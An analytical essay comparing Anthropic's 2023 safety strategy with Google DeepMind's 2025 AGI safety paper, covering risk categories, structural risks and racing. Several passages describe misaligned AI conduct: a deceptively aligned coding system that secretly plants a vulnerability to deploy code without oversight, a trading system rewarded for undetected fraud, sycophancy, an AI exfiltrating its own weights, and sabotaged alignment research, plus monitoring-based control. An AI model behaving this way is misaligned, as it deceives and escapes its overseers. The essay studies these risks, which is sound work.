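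Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that it should always act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. This caution is sensible, but it means Anthropic could be confident that alignment is easy only at a late stage, perhaps after very powerful AI has arrived. By then, much of the disruption to jobs and to the balance of power would be under way. If Anthropic had waited until then to start helping policymakers with structural risks, they would have had the least time left to act.

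When the essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, readers asked how likely each scenario was. An Anthropic employee declined to give an official distribution but wrote that views inside the company averaged out to something like a uniform prior, meaning that staff as a group favoured no part of the range. The employee added that a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying". If the three scenarios were roughly equally likely, there was about a two-in-three chance that the world was in one where the essay gives Anthropic no work on structural risk.

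### Six research directions

Anthropic groups its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work. The essay describes six directions of safety research, five of which address the first source of risk.

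Anthropic calls mechanistic interpretability its "big, risky bet". Researchers try to translate a neural network's computations into algorithms that people can understand, and hope eventually to inspect a model as a programmer reviews code. The main aim is to detect a model that behaves well in tests only because it is pretending to be aligned. If Anthropic's other methods succeed, they will produce models that pass very hard tests, which could mean either that alignment is easy or that the models are deceptive. Anthropic thinks telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Interpretability therefore also bears indirectly on structural risk, because it is the most likely source of the evidence that would justify the pivot.

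Scalable oversight addresses the shortage of good human feedback. People may misjudge a model's advice, or judge it well but not often enough to train a large system. Anthropic wants AI systems to do part of the supervising, for example by debating each other or by generating difficult inputs and training models to respond to them better. In process-oriented learning, the trainer rewards individual steps that a human expert can follow and approve, because a model rewarded only for results may find a harmful shortcut. Anthropic thinks this might be the most promising approach for systems up to, and somewhat beyond, human-level ability.

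Two further research directions concern where bad behaviour comes from. Under "understanding generalization", researchers trace a model's outputs back to its training data. If a model plays the part of a deceptive AI, they want to know whether it is nearly copying a story from that data or has learned deception as part of how it behaves as an assistant. Under "testing for dangerous failure modes", they deliberately train traits such as deception into small models and measure how the traits change with size, to anticipate problems in larger ones. Anthropic committed to not running these experiments on models capable of serious harm.

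The sixth direction, "societal impacts and evaluations", is the only one that directly addresses the second source. Anthropic wrote that it was working to predict how people might use AI systems, study their economic impact and inform policy. The finished work it cites is less ambitious. One paper analysed how large models can surprise their developers, another used adversarial testing to find offensive outputs, and a third found that models can follow instructions to reduce bias and stereotyping. These studies are useful, but they are mostly about how models behave, and none covers unemployment or the distribution of power, the main dangers Anthropic lists under the second source.

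Matuschak had "zero faith" in this programme because he thought Anthropic lacked connections to the professions it would need. He conceded that he might not know the right people there, so this is a fairly weak reason for doubt. The short list of results is a better reason, although the company was only about two years old.

### Whether the second source can wait

The claim that the risks compound is a problem for Anthropic's pivot to structural risk, which it proposes only for the optimistic scenario, where the pivot would help least with alignment. If disruption makes careless AI development more likely, reducing disruption both limits social harm and improves the chance that developers get alignment right. The second benefit is largest when alignment is hard but possible. To use invented numbers, calming a race might cut the chance of a catastrophic safety failure from 30% to 20% in an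 intermediate scenario. In an optimistic scenario, the chance might be 1% to begin with, so calming the race could reduce it by at most one percentage point.

Readers on LessWrong noticed something similar. One thought that slowing the race should be a top priority for Anthropic even on the essay's own assumptions. Another drafted a paragraph Anthropic could have included about avoiding races in intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, sharing evidence of danger between developers, and working with regulators on matters such as antitrust law. The draft is short, so length alone can't explain the omission. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI and DeepMind did, or whether it believed it had to win a race. The essay doesn't settle this. Anthropic says it needs frontier models for its research, which is a reason to keep up with competitors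 but not necessarily to beat them.

Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research and that, after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, and this became its Responsible Scaling Policy. These steps address the race, though Anthropic doesn't list any of them under the second source of risk. One LessWrong commenter doubted that holding Claude back had achieved much, guessing that word of it had reached OpenAI and encouraged the development of ChatGPT. The commenter gave this only about a 30% chance, so it is hardly evidence, but it does illustrate how little one company can do about a race by keeping its work private.

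The best defence of the essay is comparative advantage. Few organisations could study the inside of a large language model in 2023, while economists and governments could study labour markets without Anthropic's help. On this reading, the pivot to structural risk is just a plan for reassigning people if alignment turns out to be easy. Alignment researchers would then have less to do, and structural risk would be the obvious problem for them to work on next.

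Uncertainty is another reason for the order. Anthropic found it hard to predict even the near-future behaviour of AI systems, and in 2023 it had little basis for telling governments how to reorganise an economy around AI. It was reasonable to try to find out what kind of AI was coming first.

Anthropic's own defence was that the text is about research. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that it didn't discuss policy, Clark replied that the post was already long, that the company wanted "to keep the focus on safety", and that he couldn't include policy without it feeling "inelegant / orthogonal". He said his team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change with scale, worked with the American standards agency NIST on its framework for managing AI risks, and supported a national research resource that would let more people analyse large models. He had also testified in the Senate. So the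 company was already helping policymakers, without waiting to see whether alignment would prove easy.

This reply answers the charge of neglecting policy, but it raises a difficulty with the essay's definition of safety. Anthropic lists disruption as one of two answers to the question "What safety risks?". If policy is orthogonal to safety, it is unclear what would count as safety work on employment or the balance of power. Most of the work on Clark's list also concerns measuring and monitoring AI models, which is mainly a way to involve governments in the first problem.

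Comparative advantage also doesn't justify leaving the second problem, societal disruption, entirely to others, because Anthropic can see how people use Claude and outside economists can't unless it shares the data. Anthropic's portfolio hedges only against uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. "Core Views" offers no scenarios for how severe the disruption might be. If alignment were moderately difficult and mass unemployment came first, the essay would class the situation as "intermediate" and give Anthropic a purely technical role.

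Anthropic expanded its work on the second source of risk while the difficulty of alignment was still an open question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, compares the difficulty of alignment with that of past feats of engineering and science. He argues that it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that there hasn't been much evidence to rule this out. The Verge profiled Anthropic's nine-person societal impacts team, which had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or the company's other big competitors, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*.

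In March 2026 Anthropic combined that team with its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, to form the Anthropic Institute under Clark. The institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The research now covers the subjects that were missing in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, the economists track how people use AI tools in every sector of the economy and publish the data for policymakers.

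Anthropic's account of its goals has also widened. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five "pillars", the first of which is the technical problems of AI safety. The others are safety practice backed by law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. In a 2026 essay, chief executive Dario Amodei included macroeconomics and the balance of power among five policy areas he wanted to rethink.

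So Anthropic didn't treat its 2023 condition as a reason to wait. But the Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning and to work with outsiders on the risks. This resembles the role the company gave itself in the pessimistic scenario, which was to supply evidence that the world's institutions would have to act on.

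## How Google DeepMind's 2025 paper defines its four risk areas

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind put risks in the same area if similar measures would prevent them, a rule that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stated. Which measures would work depends largely on who, if anyone, means to do harm. The areas therefore differ by intent, regardless of whether the harm involves hacking, viruses or something else.

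Two of the paper's examples show why someone might prefer not to sort risks by subject. In its example of misuse, a hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out by overloading it. Both would count as infrastructure risks, but they need different fixes. Training a model to refuse hackers could help with the first and better maintenance records with the second, but neither would help with the other. One can also imagine an agent that has the maintenance records and overloads the line anyway, because its training rewarded it only for meeting demand. That would be misalignment, and the developer would have to fix the training or catch the agent while it was overloading the line.

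The first International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control as a risk of its own, while Shah and colleagues use the same rule to divide it among three areas. They call it misuse if someone deliberately releases an AI system from human control, because they expect the defences to resemble those against terrorists who use AI to develop weapons. They call it misalignment if the system escapes control and nobody wanted it to, and a structural risk if people hand over decisions bit by bit until they are no longer in charge. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to treat this last case as a fourth category, and DeepMind puts it out of scope.

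### The four definitions

| Area | Definition | Who means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the AI system "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer" | The user |
| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers" | The AI system, in a very broad sense |
| Mistake | The AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. The user did not ask for or intend the harm, and the sequence of outputs was relatively short | Nobody |
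| Structural risk | No human or AI intends the harm, and its cause extends over so long a time that there is in principle "plenty of time to counteract it" | Nobody |

"Uses" includes modifying and deploying a system as well as asking it for something, so a thief who strips the safeguards from a stolen model is misusing it. "Relatively short" means short enough that society stays roughly the same while the system acts. None of the definitions depends on how bad the harm is, so the paper's examples can include advice to put glue on pizza, although its plan concerns only severe harm.

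DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both refer to what the developer intends. OpenAI's 2025 definition of misuse refers to laws and democratic values, which makes it hard to apply when a government legalises its own surveillance. Under DeepMind's definition, that government is misusing a model if the developer didn't want it used for such surveillance, even if that use is legal. DeepMind's definition is easier to apply, but it makes the developer the judge of what counts as misuse, and it excludes harm that the developer wants from both misuse and misalignment.

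### What it means for a system to know

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the system "knew" that it was causing harm. They count any knowledge in the system or in the process that trained it, even if the system isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't report it if asked.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper defines a system as misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process or both. If researchers could train a probe (a simple program that reads a language model's internal activity) to predict the factor, it counts as intrinsic even if the model cannot put it into words. An *extrinsic reason* is a factor in the system's surroundings that the system had no information about.

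The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is an AI telling a joke about death that would normally be funny, when the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. Nothing inside the system or its training could have revealed this, so the joke is a mistake.

A system that helps a bank decide on loans might disproportionately reject applicants from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. This counts as misalignment because the cause is in the model and the designers wouldn't endorse it. The model doesn't have to dislike anyone or be hiding anything.

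The sycophantic assistant is a similar case. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and said they liked or disliked it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. Two possible reasons for this are both intrinsic. Human raters may have given better marks during training to answers that matched their own views. Some part of the model may also infer how the user feels and adjust the verdict without checking whether the argument is any good.

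The trading example uses the broadest sense of "know". A developer trains a system to trade on the stock market, rewards it for making money, and penalises it when it gets caught trading on inside information. Undetected fraud therefore earns a reward. Training may then favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. An investigator could question such a system at length without catching it in a lie. The paper still counts this as knowingly causing harm, because the reward for undetected fraud is part of the system's training.

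This account of knowledge fits the sorting rule, though it sounds perverse on its own. DeepMind's main idea for preventing misalignment is informed oversight. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse it, that would be enough to rule out misalignment. Any harmful output can therefore be sorted by asking whether such overseers would have stopped it. They would have rejected the loan decision once they saw what drove it, but they would have allowed the joke, since they wouldn't have known about the funeral either. Studying the model more closely also wouldn't help in DeepMind's more dangerous example of the same kind as the joke, in which an AI system designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties.

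The test is harder to apply to the glue example. Nobody withheld facts about the user's surroundings, and the system could read the sarcastic text. It failed because it couldn't recognise sarcasm, which seems to be a limitation of the system itself. DeepMind could answer that a system with this weakness had no way of predicting the harm, and its paper does attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities as well as a lack of information. But then the boundary between mistakes and misalignment moves as AI improves. If a better model has learned that people shouldn't eat glue, and a probe can find this in its internal activity, the same advice from that model is misalignment. This may not matter much for planning, since overseers would also have more to find in the better model, but it would matter to anyone counting incidents, because the same answer could be classified differently from one year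 to the next.

### How much "misalignment" covers

Misalignment in this sense is much broader than deception. It includes systems that hide what they are doing, but also systems with an "instinctive" bias, systems that believe a harmful action is good, and systems that do harm openly. It is also broader than the definition in DeepMind's announcement, where Dragan and colleagues write that misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues a goal that differs from human intentions. The loan model has no obvious goal, so it fits that definition poorly.

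The authors are still most worried about deception, in a form they call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. In the paper's example, a company rewards a system for how many of its code changes go live. The system learns to pursue getting changes live rather than writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice them. Once the developers trust it with more permissions and less supervision, it secretly adds a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight.

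Training can produce such a system in two ways. In specification gaming, the developer rewards the wrong thing, as this company did. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits everything it saw in training and causes bad behaviour only in new situations. The authors considered specification gaming very common and thought that systems would very likely learn to plan towards goals as they became more capable. They were least sure whether misgeneralisation would produce harmful long-term goals, which they rated anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In April 2025 they had examples of goal misgeneralisation, but none in which it produced long-term goals.

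In another respect, DeepMind's definition of misalignment is narrower than some researchers' idea of alignment, which includes aligning many AI systems with many people at once ("multi-multi alignment"). If every company had an assistant that did exactly what its developer and owner wanted, but the owners' aims clashed badly, no single assistant would be misaligned by DeepMind's test, however terrible the result. DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that it is taking only a subset of the concerns that the literature has treated as alignment, and that most harms of this kind would be structural risks in its terms. Because its plan covers misalignment but not structural risk, most of these harms fall outside the plan.

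### Two definitions of structural risk

Shah and colleagues define structural risk twice, and the definitions differ slightly. The summary at the front of the paper describes harm that arises among several actors and would not have been prevented by changing any one of them. This counterfactual comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), and Shah and colleagues extend it to changes in a single AI system's alignment and safety controls.

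The definition in the table above, from the chapter on risk areas, identifies structural risks by elimination. They differ from misuse and misalignment because they involve no intent, and from mistakes because they develop over a long time scale. The number of actors no longer matters. Structural risks can come from complex interactions or the way society works, but also from "individual human proclivities".

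If the trading programs of a hundred banks reacted to one another and crashed a market in ten minutes, the crash would be structural by the first definition, because fixing one program would not have prevented it. It would be too fast to meet the second definition, unless one counts the years in which the banks came to depend on such programs. Someone slowly giving up their friends for an AI companion fits the second definition but not obviously the first, because a different companion might have prevented the harm. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" includes social companions in its list of structural problems, so it seems to follow the second definition there. It also lists dictatorships that AI surveillance helps to make permanent, which is an odd fit for a definition that requires that nobody intend the harm.

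The time scale is the weaker part of the second definition. The paper assumes that AI could automate research and set off a feedback loop, leaving developers very little calendar time to notice problems and react. An unintended harm involving thousands of actors could then also arrive quickly. Having plenty of time also doesn't help if nobody can coordinate. If rigid railway timetables did help cause the First World War, European governments had years to loosen them. The first definition is the better guide to whether a problem is structural.

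### What DeepMind proposes for misuse and misalignment

For misuse, DeepMind wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would do harm with them. Its researchers work out how an attacker could cause severe harm with AI, then test whether a model has the capabilities this would take. If it does, DeepMind trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts the riskiest capabilities to vetted users, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. Internal or external "red teams" then try to defeat these safeguards, with extra advantages to make up for a real attacker's greater effort. Removing a capability would be better, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it. DeepMind also wants to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching vulnerabilities in infrastructure before attackers find them.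 All of this requires DeepMind to recognise a danger before attackers exploit it. Filan (2025) put this to Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP. Albanie agreed and said that developers have to keep scanning for new risks.

DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. Like Anthropic, DeepMind wants AI systems to help people judge a model's outputs, for example through debate. Developers then train the model on these judgements and look for unusual situations in which it might still go wrong. In the second, developers assume that the first has failed and treat the model as a company might treat an employee it doesn't trust, with limited access and constant monitoring. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that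 uses more. Interpretability could strengthen both lines, but in 2025 DeepMind thought it too immature for the uses it had in mind.

### Where the areas overlap

Shah and colleagues say the four areas are not a categorisation, because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In their example of an overlap, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They expect that combining the measures from both areas will usually be enough, but leave room for future work on measures specific to such combinations. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, also notes in *On Google's Safety Plan* that Google doesn't claim the list is exhaustive or exclusive.

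Misuse and misalignment overlap more than the example suggests. Suppose a user who intends harm tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon. This is misuse, but the model may well contain the information that its answer is harmful and that its developer wouldn't want it to answer, which makes it misaligned too. When Filan raised this, Albanie conceded the point and said the areas are mainly useful for organising mitigations, because misuse requires a focus on human actors and misalignment requires a focus on the AI's goals and how it learns. This is a reasonable defence of the four areas as a planning tool, but not as an inventory of what can go wrong.

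Even as a planning tool, the division is hard to apply when AI systems interact. Filan described one AI asking another for information that would help it do harm. The first AI is misaligned, and it is misusing the second. Developers can guard against misuse by checking who a customer is and what they have done before, but Albanie pointed out that they can't draw on such outside history when the suspect is an AI. He said the paper defers the question of what dangerous requests between AI systems look like. The paper also doesn't explicitly address harm that builds up across many actors, perhaps using several companies' models, when no single actor does enough to stand out.

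Sorting by remedy also makes it easy to overlook that a remedy for one risk can worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance. DeepMind's plan already follows part of this advice, since its second line of defence is a form of AI control. Its definitions may also slightly reduce the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse. A model that helps a terrorist against its developer's wishes is not fully aligned in DeepMind's sense, so perfect alignment would include refusing to help. But someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to follow their own instructions, and techniques that make a model reliably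 pursue its developer's goals may work just as well for the thief's goals.

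## What Google DeepMind's paper leaves out, and why

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (Shah et al., 2025) defines four risk areas but plans for only two of them. It devotes about 37 pages to addressing misalignment and 14 to addressing misuse. Mistakes get about two pages and structural risks about one, and much of that space explains why they are out of scope. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper overstated this coverage by describing a "systematic and comprehensive approach" with "a deeper focus" on misuse and misalignment.

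The authors state their limits openly, though readers have to collect them from several parts of the paper.

| What the authors leave out | Where they state it | Their reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below the "severe" threshold | Footnote to the extended abstract; introduction | Developers can watch for such harm and respond after it happens | Excluded |
| Mistakes | Extended abstract; section 4.3 | Severe harm is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and ordinary safety engineering works | Excluded |
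| Structural risks | Extended abstract; limitations; sections 2.1 and 4.4 | Each often needs its own approach, along with norms or institutions that a developer can't easily create | Excluded, with approaches deferred |
| Governance | Extended abstract; limitations; introduction | It needs wider engagement from society, and the paper describes one company's approach | Handed to governance |
| Goal drift | Extended abstract; section 2.1 | AI systems were not yet good enough at learning while in use | Deferred |
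| New risks from superintelligence | Extended abstract; section 2.1 | Nobody knows yet which new capabilities it would have | Deferred |
| AI systems that edit their own weights | Section 2.1 | The authors don't expect this in the foreseeable future | Deferred |

Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". Even their plan for misuse depends on governance, because if DeepMind guards its models well and a competitor doesn't, an attacker can use the competitor's. They hope for common standards to keep competition from pushing all developers to do less for safety.

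Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, told Filan, in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, that the paper's scope also leaves out the suffering of AI systems. (The interview came out in July 2025, but they recorded it just after the paper's release.)

### Harm below the threshold

For most risks from a new technology, Shah and colleagues recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases the technology in stages, watches for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens its safety measures where problems appear. They think premature precautions can often backfire. They cite airline regulation as an example of rules that were not worth keeping, since deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

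Fixing problems after they appear fails as a strategy when the first incident could be a disaster. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Google DeepMind's paper covers only risks that need this kind of advance work, which is a sensible way to divide the job.

Google DeepMind doesn't say exactly where severe harm begins. It doesn't count a harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, as severe, while the permanent destruction of humanity clearly is. It leaves the cases in between for society to judge. But it can't leave that judgement entirely to society, because it needs some idea of what counts as severe before it can call severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

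The rule about regular harms creates a bigger problem, because some researchers expect a catastrophe to build up from many small harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how minor disruptions could gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, attributes a similar account to Kasirzadeh, who contrasts it with predictions of abrupt disaster.

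On this account, DeepMind's scope would exclude the same danger twice, first because each disruption would fall below the threshold while the problem was building up, and then because the eventual catastrophe would mostly count as structural. Observing and mitigating might not help much either, because anyone reading the incident reports would see many separate small problems. It is uncertain whether harms add up like this, but the threshold makes it hard for anyone following DeepMind's approach to notice if they do.

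### Mistakes

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because nobody intends the harm, so standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. It has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, although they admit that this partly reflects their high threshold for severe harm. They also argue that where deliberate attacks are a danger, defences have to withstand them and should therefore stop mistakes too.

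Google DeepMind's authors expect mistakes to matter more as AI systems act more in the world, often without context that a person would have. For example, medical staff pass on much important information by word of mouth, so a system that sees only digital records may make a poor decision. A system that breaks a problem into many nested parts may also lose sight of the overall aim or misuse the partial results. The authors compare this to the Challenger disaster, in which upper management didn't take low-level concerns seriously enough.

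The human safety record is also an imperfect guide to AI. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors point out that automating today's human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could have results well beyond what people accomplish. If every hospital used the same model, one misunderstanding could affect patients everywhere rather than only one doctor's patients. Even so, most such mistakes would be far from severe in DeepMind's sense, and the argument for excluding them is reasonable for most uses of AI.

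*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names two settings where its argument for leaving out AI mistakes is weaker: scientific research and military use. An AI system doing novel research might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. It might have done this with mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, if scientists had not already warned about it. The stakes in military use are extreme, and competition could lead militaries to deploy AI despite the risks.

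The paper offers four remedies for mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages, and using "shields" that check each action before the system carries it out. An AI system for cooling data centres used a shield to stay within safe operating limits, and developers of self-driving cars deploy in stages. In both cases, engineers had a good idea of what could go wrong.

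These remedies are much less suited to dangerous discoveries. Nobody can build defences against a technology before someone recognises its danger. Keeping AI away from extreme stakes is difficult when a research project looks harmless until it succeeds, and Shah and colleagues count faster scientific discovery among the main benefits of AGI. A more capable system might foresee more dangers, but it would also make more discoveries.

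Filan asked Albanie about unrecognised dangers from misuse, citing Nick Bostrom's example of a world in which anyone could make a powerful explosive by microwaving sand. They also discussed ice-nine, a fictional form of water that solidifies any ordinary water it touches. Filan said that much the same thing has happened with certain real chemicals, and that more than one drug no longer works because of it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they don't fully cover the possibility of AI scientists inventing technologies that favour attackers.

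For military use, the obvious remedy is a ban on AI in settings where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm. The authors note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but a ban is a governance measure that rivals would have to agree on, and the competition that makes military mistakes likely also makes agreement hard. Military use is one of the two exceptions to the authors' argument about mistakes, and it depends on structural problems that they also exclude.

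Competition also weakens the main argument, which holds only "as long as we continue to apply" ordinary precautions to AI. Uber's engineers had an emergency brake and switched it off under commercial pressure. In cases like this, the machine makes a mistake and people are negligent. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that negligent events nobody intended might account for most of the existential risk from AI. That is one reader's interpretation of a guess, so it is weak evidence about the odds, but an argument based on good safety engineering doesn't cover negligence.

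### Structural risks and the developer's part in them

DeepMind's authors think a single technical solution for most structural risks is unlikely, and that people may need a broad political discussion even to decide what would count as a solution. Their examples, which they say may or may not involve severe harm, are very different from each other:

- For individuals, AI entertainment and companions may distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships. AI may take over so much work that people lose their sense of achievement. If AI generates most information, people may not know what to trust.
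- For societies, AI systems may take on so many political and economic responsibilities that humanity gradually loses control. Misinformation and inequality may make democracies harder to run, while surveillance makes dictatorships more stable. If everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice, society's values may become fixed. AI systems may also be conscious, which would raise the question of how people ought to treat them.
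- At a global scale, AI may make deniable attacks easier and upset the balance between attack and defence.

No single measure would deal with both deniable attacks and a lost sense of achievement, which supports the claim that each problem needs its own approach.

The list gives less support to the claim that developers have little power. A developer decides whether its companion app is designed to keep lonely people talking, and how its assistant answers moral questions. If everyone relied on one assistant, its developer could do more about the problem than most governments could.

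Developers have less control over what happens to jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* supports DeepMind on this point, because the hazard it describes is AI that is good at many tasks, which is largely what people want from AI. It concludes that most of the risk management has to happen later, when society integrates AI and makes sure people can still meet their basic needs.

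Racing is the hardest case for DeepMind's reasoning. Shah and colleagues argue that one company's caution may not achieve much, since an incautious developer could race ahead anyway. This is a fair point about the limits of restraint, but it treats the careful company as if it had no part in the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes rivals responding to a breakthrough by rushing out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. Even a careful developer can set this off by announcing a better model. Anything a company does to improve its own chance of winning reduces everyone else's, so developers as a group will put more effort into winning than is good for society.

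*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) partly supports DeepMind, because it finds that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but has trouble doing so across borders. No company can settle the rivalry between the United States and China, but companies can still do something about the race. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts could revise their ratings after reading each other's comments, one participant thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". Another wrote that races encourage the very large AI providers to lobby for deregulation or create de facto standards. These are individual comments, not findings of the whole panel. But if the point about lobbying is right, developers already have some influence over the norms and institutions that Shah and colleagues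 consider hard for them to shape.

A developer may even have selfish reasons to slow down. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, as people who favour racing often assume, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing leaves less time for careful development, that people may overestimate its benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, the possibility that others might race is a weaker excuse for racing than it seems.

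Shah and colleagues think their work has some use against structural risks. They argue that techniques for aligning models to "arbitrary training targets" would let governments regulate AI with "fuzzy specifications". For example, a law might forbid companion apps from making lonely people dependent on them. Nobody could write an exact test for dependence, but a developer could still comply if it could train a model to follow a loosely worded aim.

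This is a real benefit, but someone has to pass the law first. Because the target can be arbitrary, the techniques would also work for others. A dictatorship could use them to build a more dependable censor, and the paper lists more stable dictatorships among its examples of structural harm.

The best defence of the paper's scope is that technical staff should write about what they know. According to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest force in what actually happens, at a technical level, to make AI systems safe. He says his team now struggles less with finding the ideal approach than with getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. This explains why a safety team would concentrate on misuse and misalignment. But the authors present the paper as Google DeepMind's approach, and the company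 as a whole also decides what to release, when to release it and what to ask of governments. (DeepMind has since done some work on risks among many AI agents.)

### What the authors defer

Shah and colleagues prefer to defer work on risks that depend on capabilities nobody can yet foresee. Safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability arises, and early work may turn out to be unnecessary. They expect enough warning because large, sudden jumps in general AI capabilities have been rare.

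Goal drift is the paper's most detailed example. A system that learns a great deal while in use might change its understanding of the world so much that its goals change too, and its safety training might then no longer work. The authors thought AI systems were still far from this. They cited a forecast that AI would lag behind people at learning how to learn for a long time, and technical limits on how much step-by-step reasoning current models could do. They also pointed to ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI, and said developers should keep monitoring the skill it tests.

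The paper defers the problem of goal drift partly because of that benchmark, which is now a weaker reason to wait. AI models have gone from very low to high scores on its first version, although its creators have since released harder ones. The higher scores don't show that models' goals drift, and DeepMind's authors expected many of their techniques to extend to goal drift anyway.

Google DeepMind's plan for superintelligence, which it calls bootstrapping, is to have aligned AI systems align their successors, and eventually do this better than people could. The plan depends entirely on the company's first line of defence, training a model that pursues the intended goal. Monitoring and access limits might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they wouldn't make it try its best at alignment research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged the work.

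Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, worries that choices which seem good now could leave people unable to steer the future, even before AI takes over. He thinks the best reason to study distant risks early is to find out which paths to avoid. His objection seems stronger for structural risks than for goal drift, because a developer can add a safeguard to its next model, but a country whose economy already depends on AI can't easily end that dependence.

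### Plenty of time, or very little

Section 4.4 of the paper assumes there will be plenty of time to counteract structural risks, but some 20 pages earlier the paper says automated AI research could plausibly leave "very little calendar time" to react.

Their case for this acceleration includes a simple growth model. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power, *c*. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, then

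$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas, and θ is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before. As an invented example, suppose λ exceeds β by 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. The tenth doubling would then take about 16 days, and all ten would take about three years and four months.

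Nobody knows whether λ is larger than β. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of λ divided by β, where a value above 1 means acceleration. The estimate for computer chess, where data is easiest to find, is 0.83. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also omits the need for large experiments, which biases its growth predictions upward, and growth in computing power, which biases them downward. Shah and colleagues conclude only that developers should be prepared for rapid acceleration, and they also cite economists who expect AI to have quite modest effects.

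If AI progress doesn't accelerate, the two statements don't conflict. If it does, DeepMind addresses the conflict for its technical work by assuming that AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly relative to computing power and research effort, even if they rise sharply over calendar time. Developers can therefore schedule safety reviews by research effort instead of by date.

Filan asked how this could work, since people need time to run a test, think about the results and build a safeguard. Albanie replied that developers would carefully measure how good their models were at research and reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals. Filan then imagined that DeepMind's staff could barely produce new safeguards every three days, and that the interval then shrank to a day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI researchers would then have to do a lot of the work. He said that if developers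 couldn't become confident enough in that arrangement, progress would have to stop.

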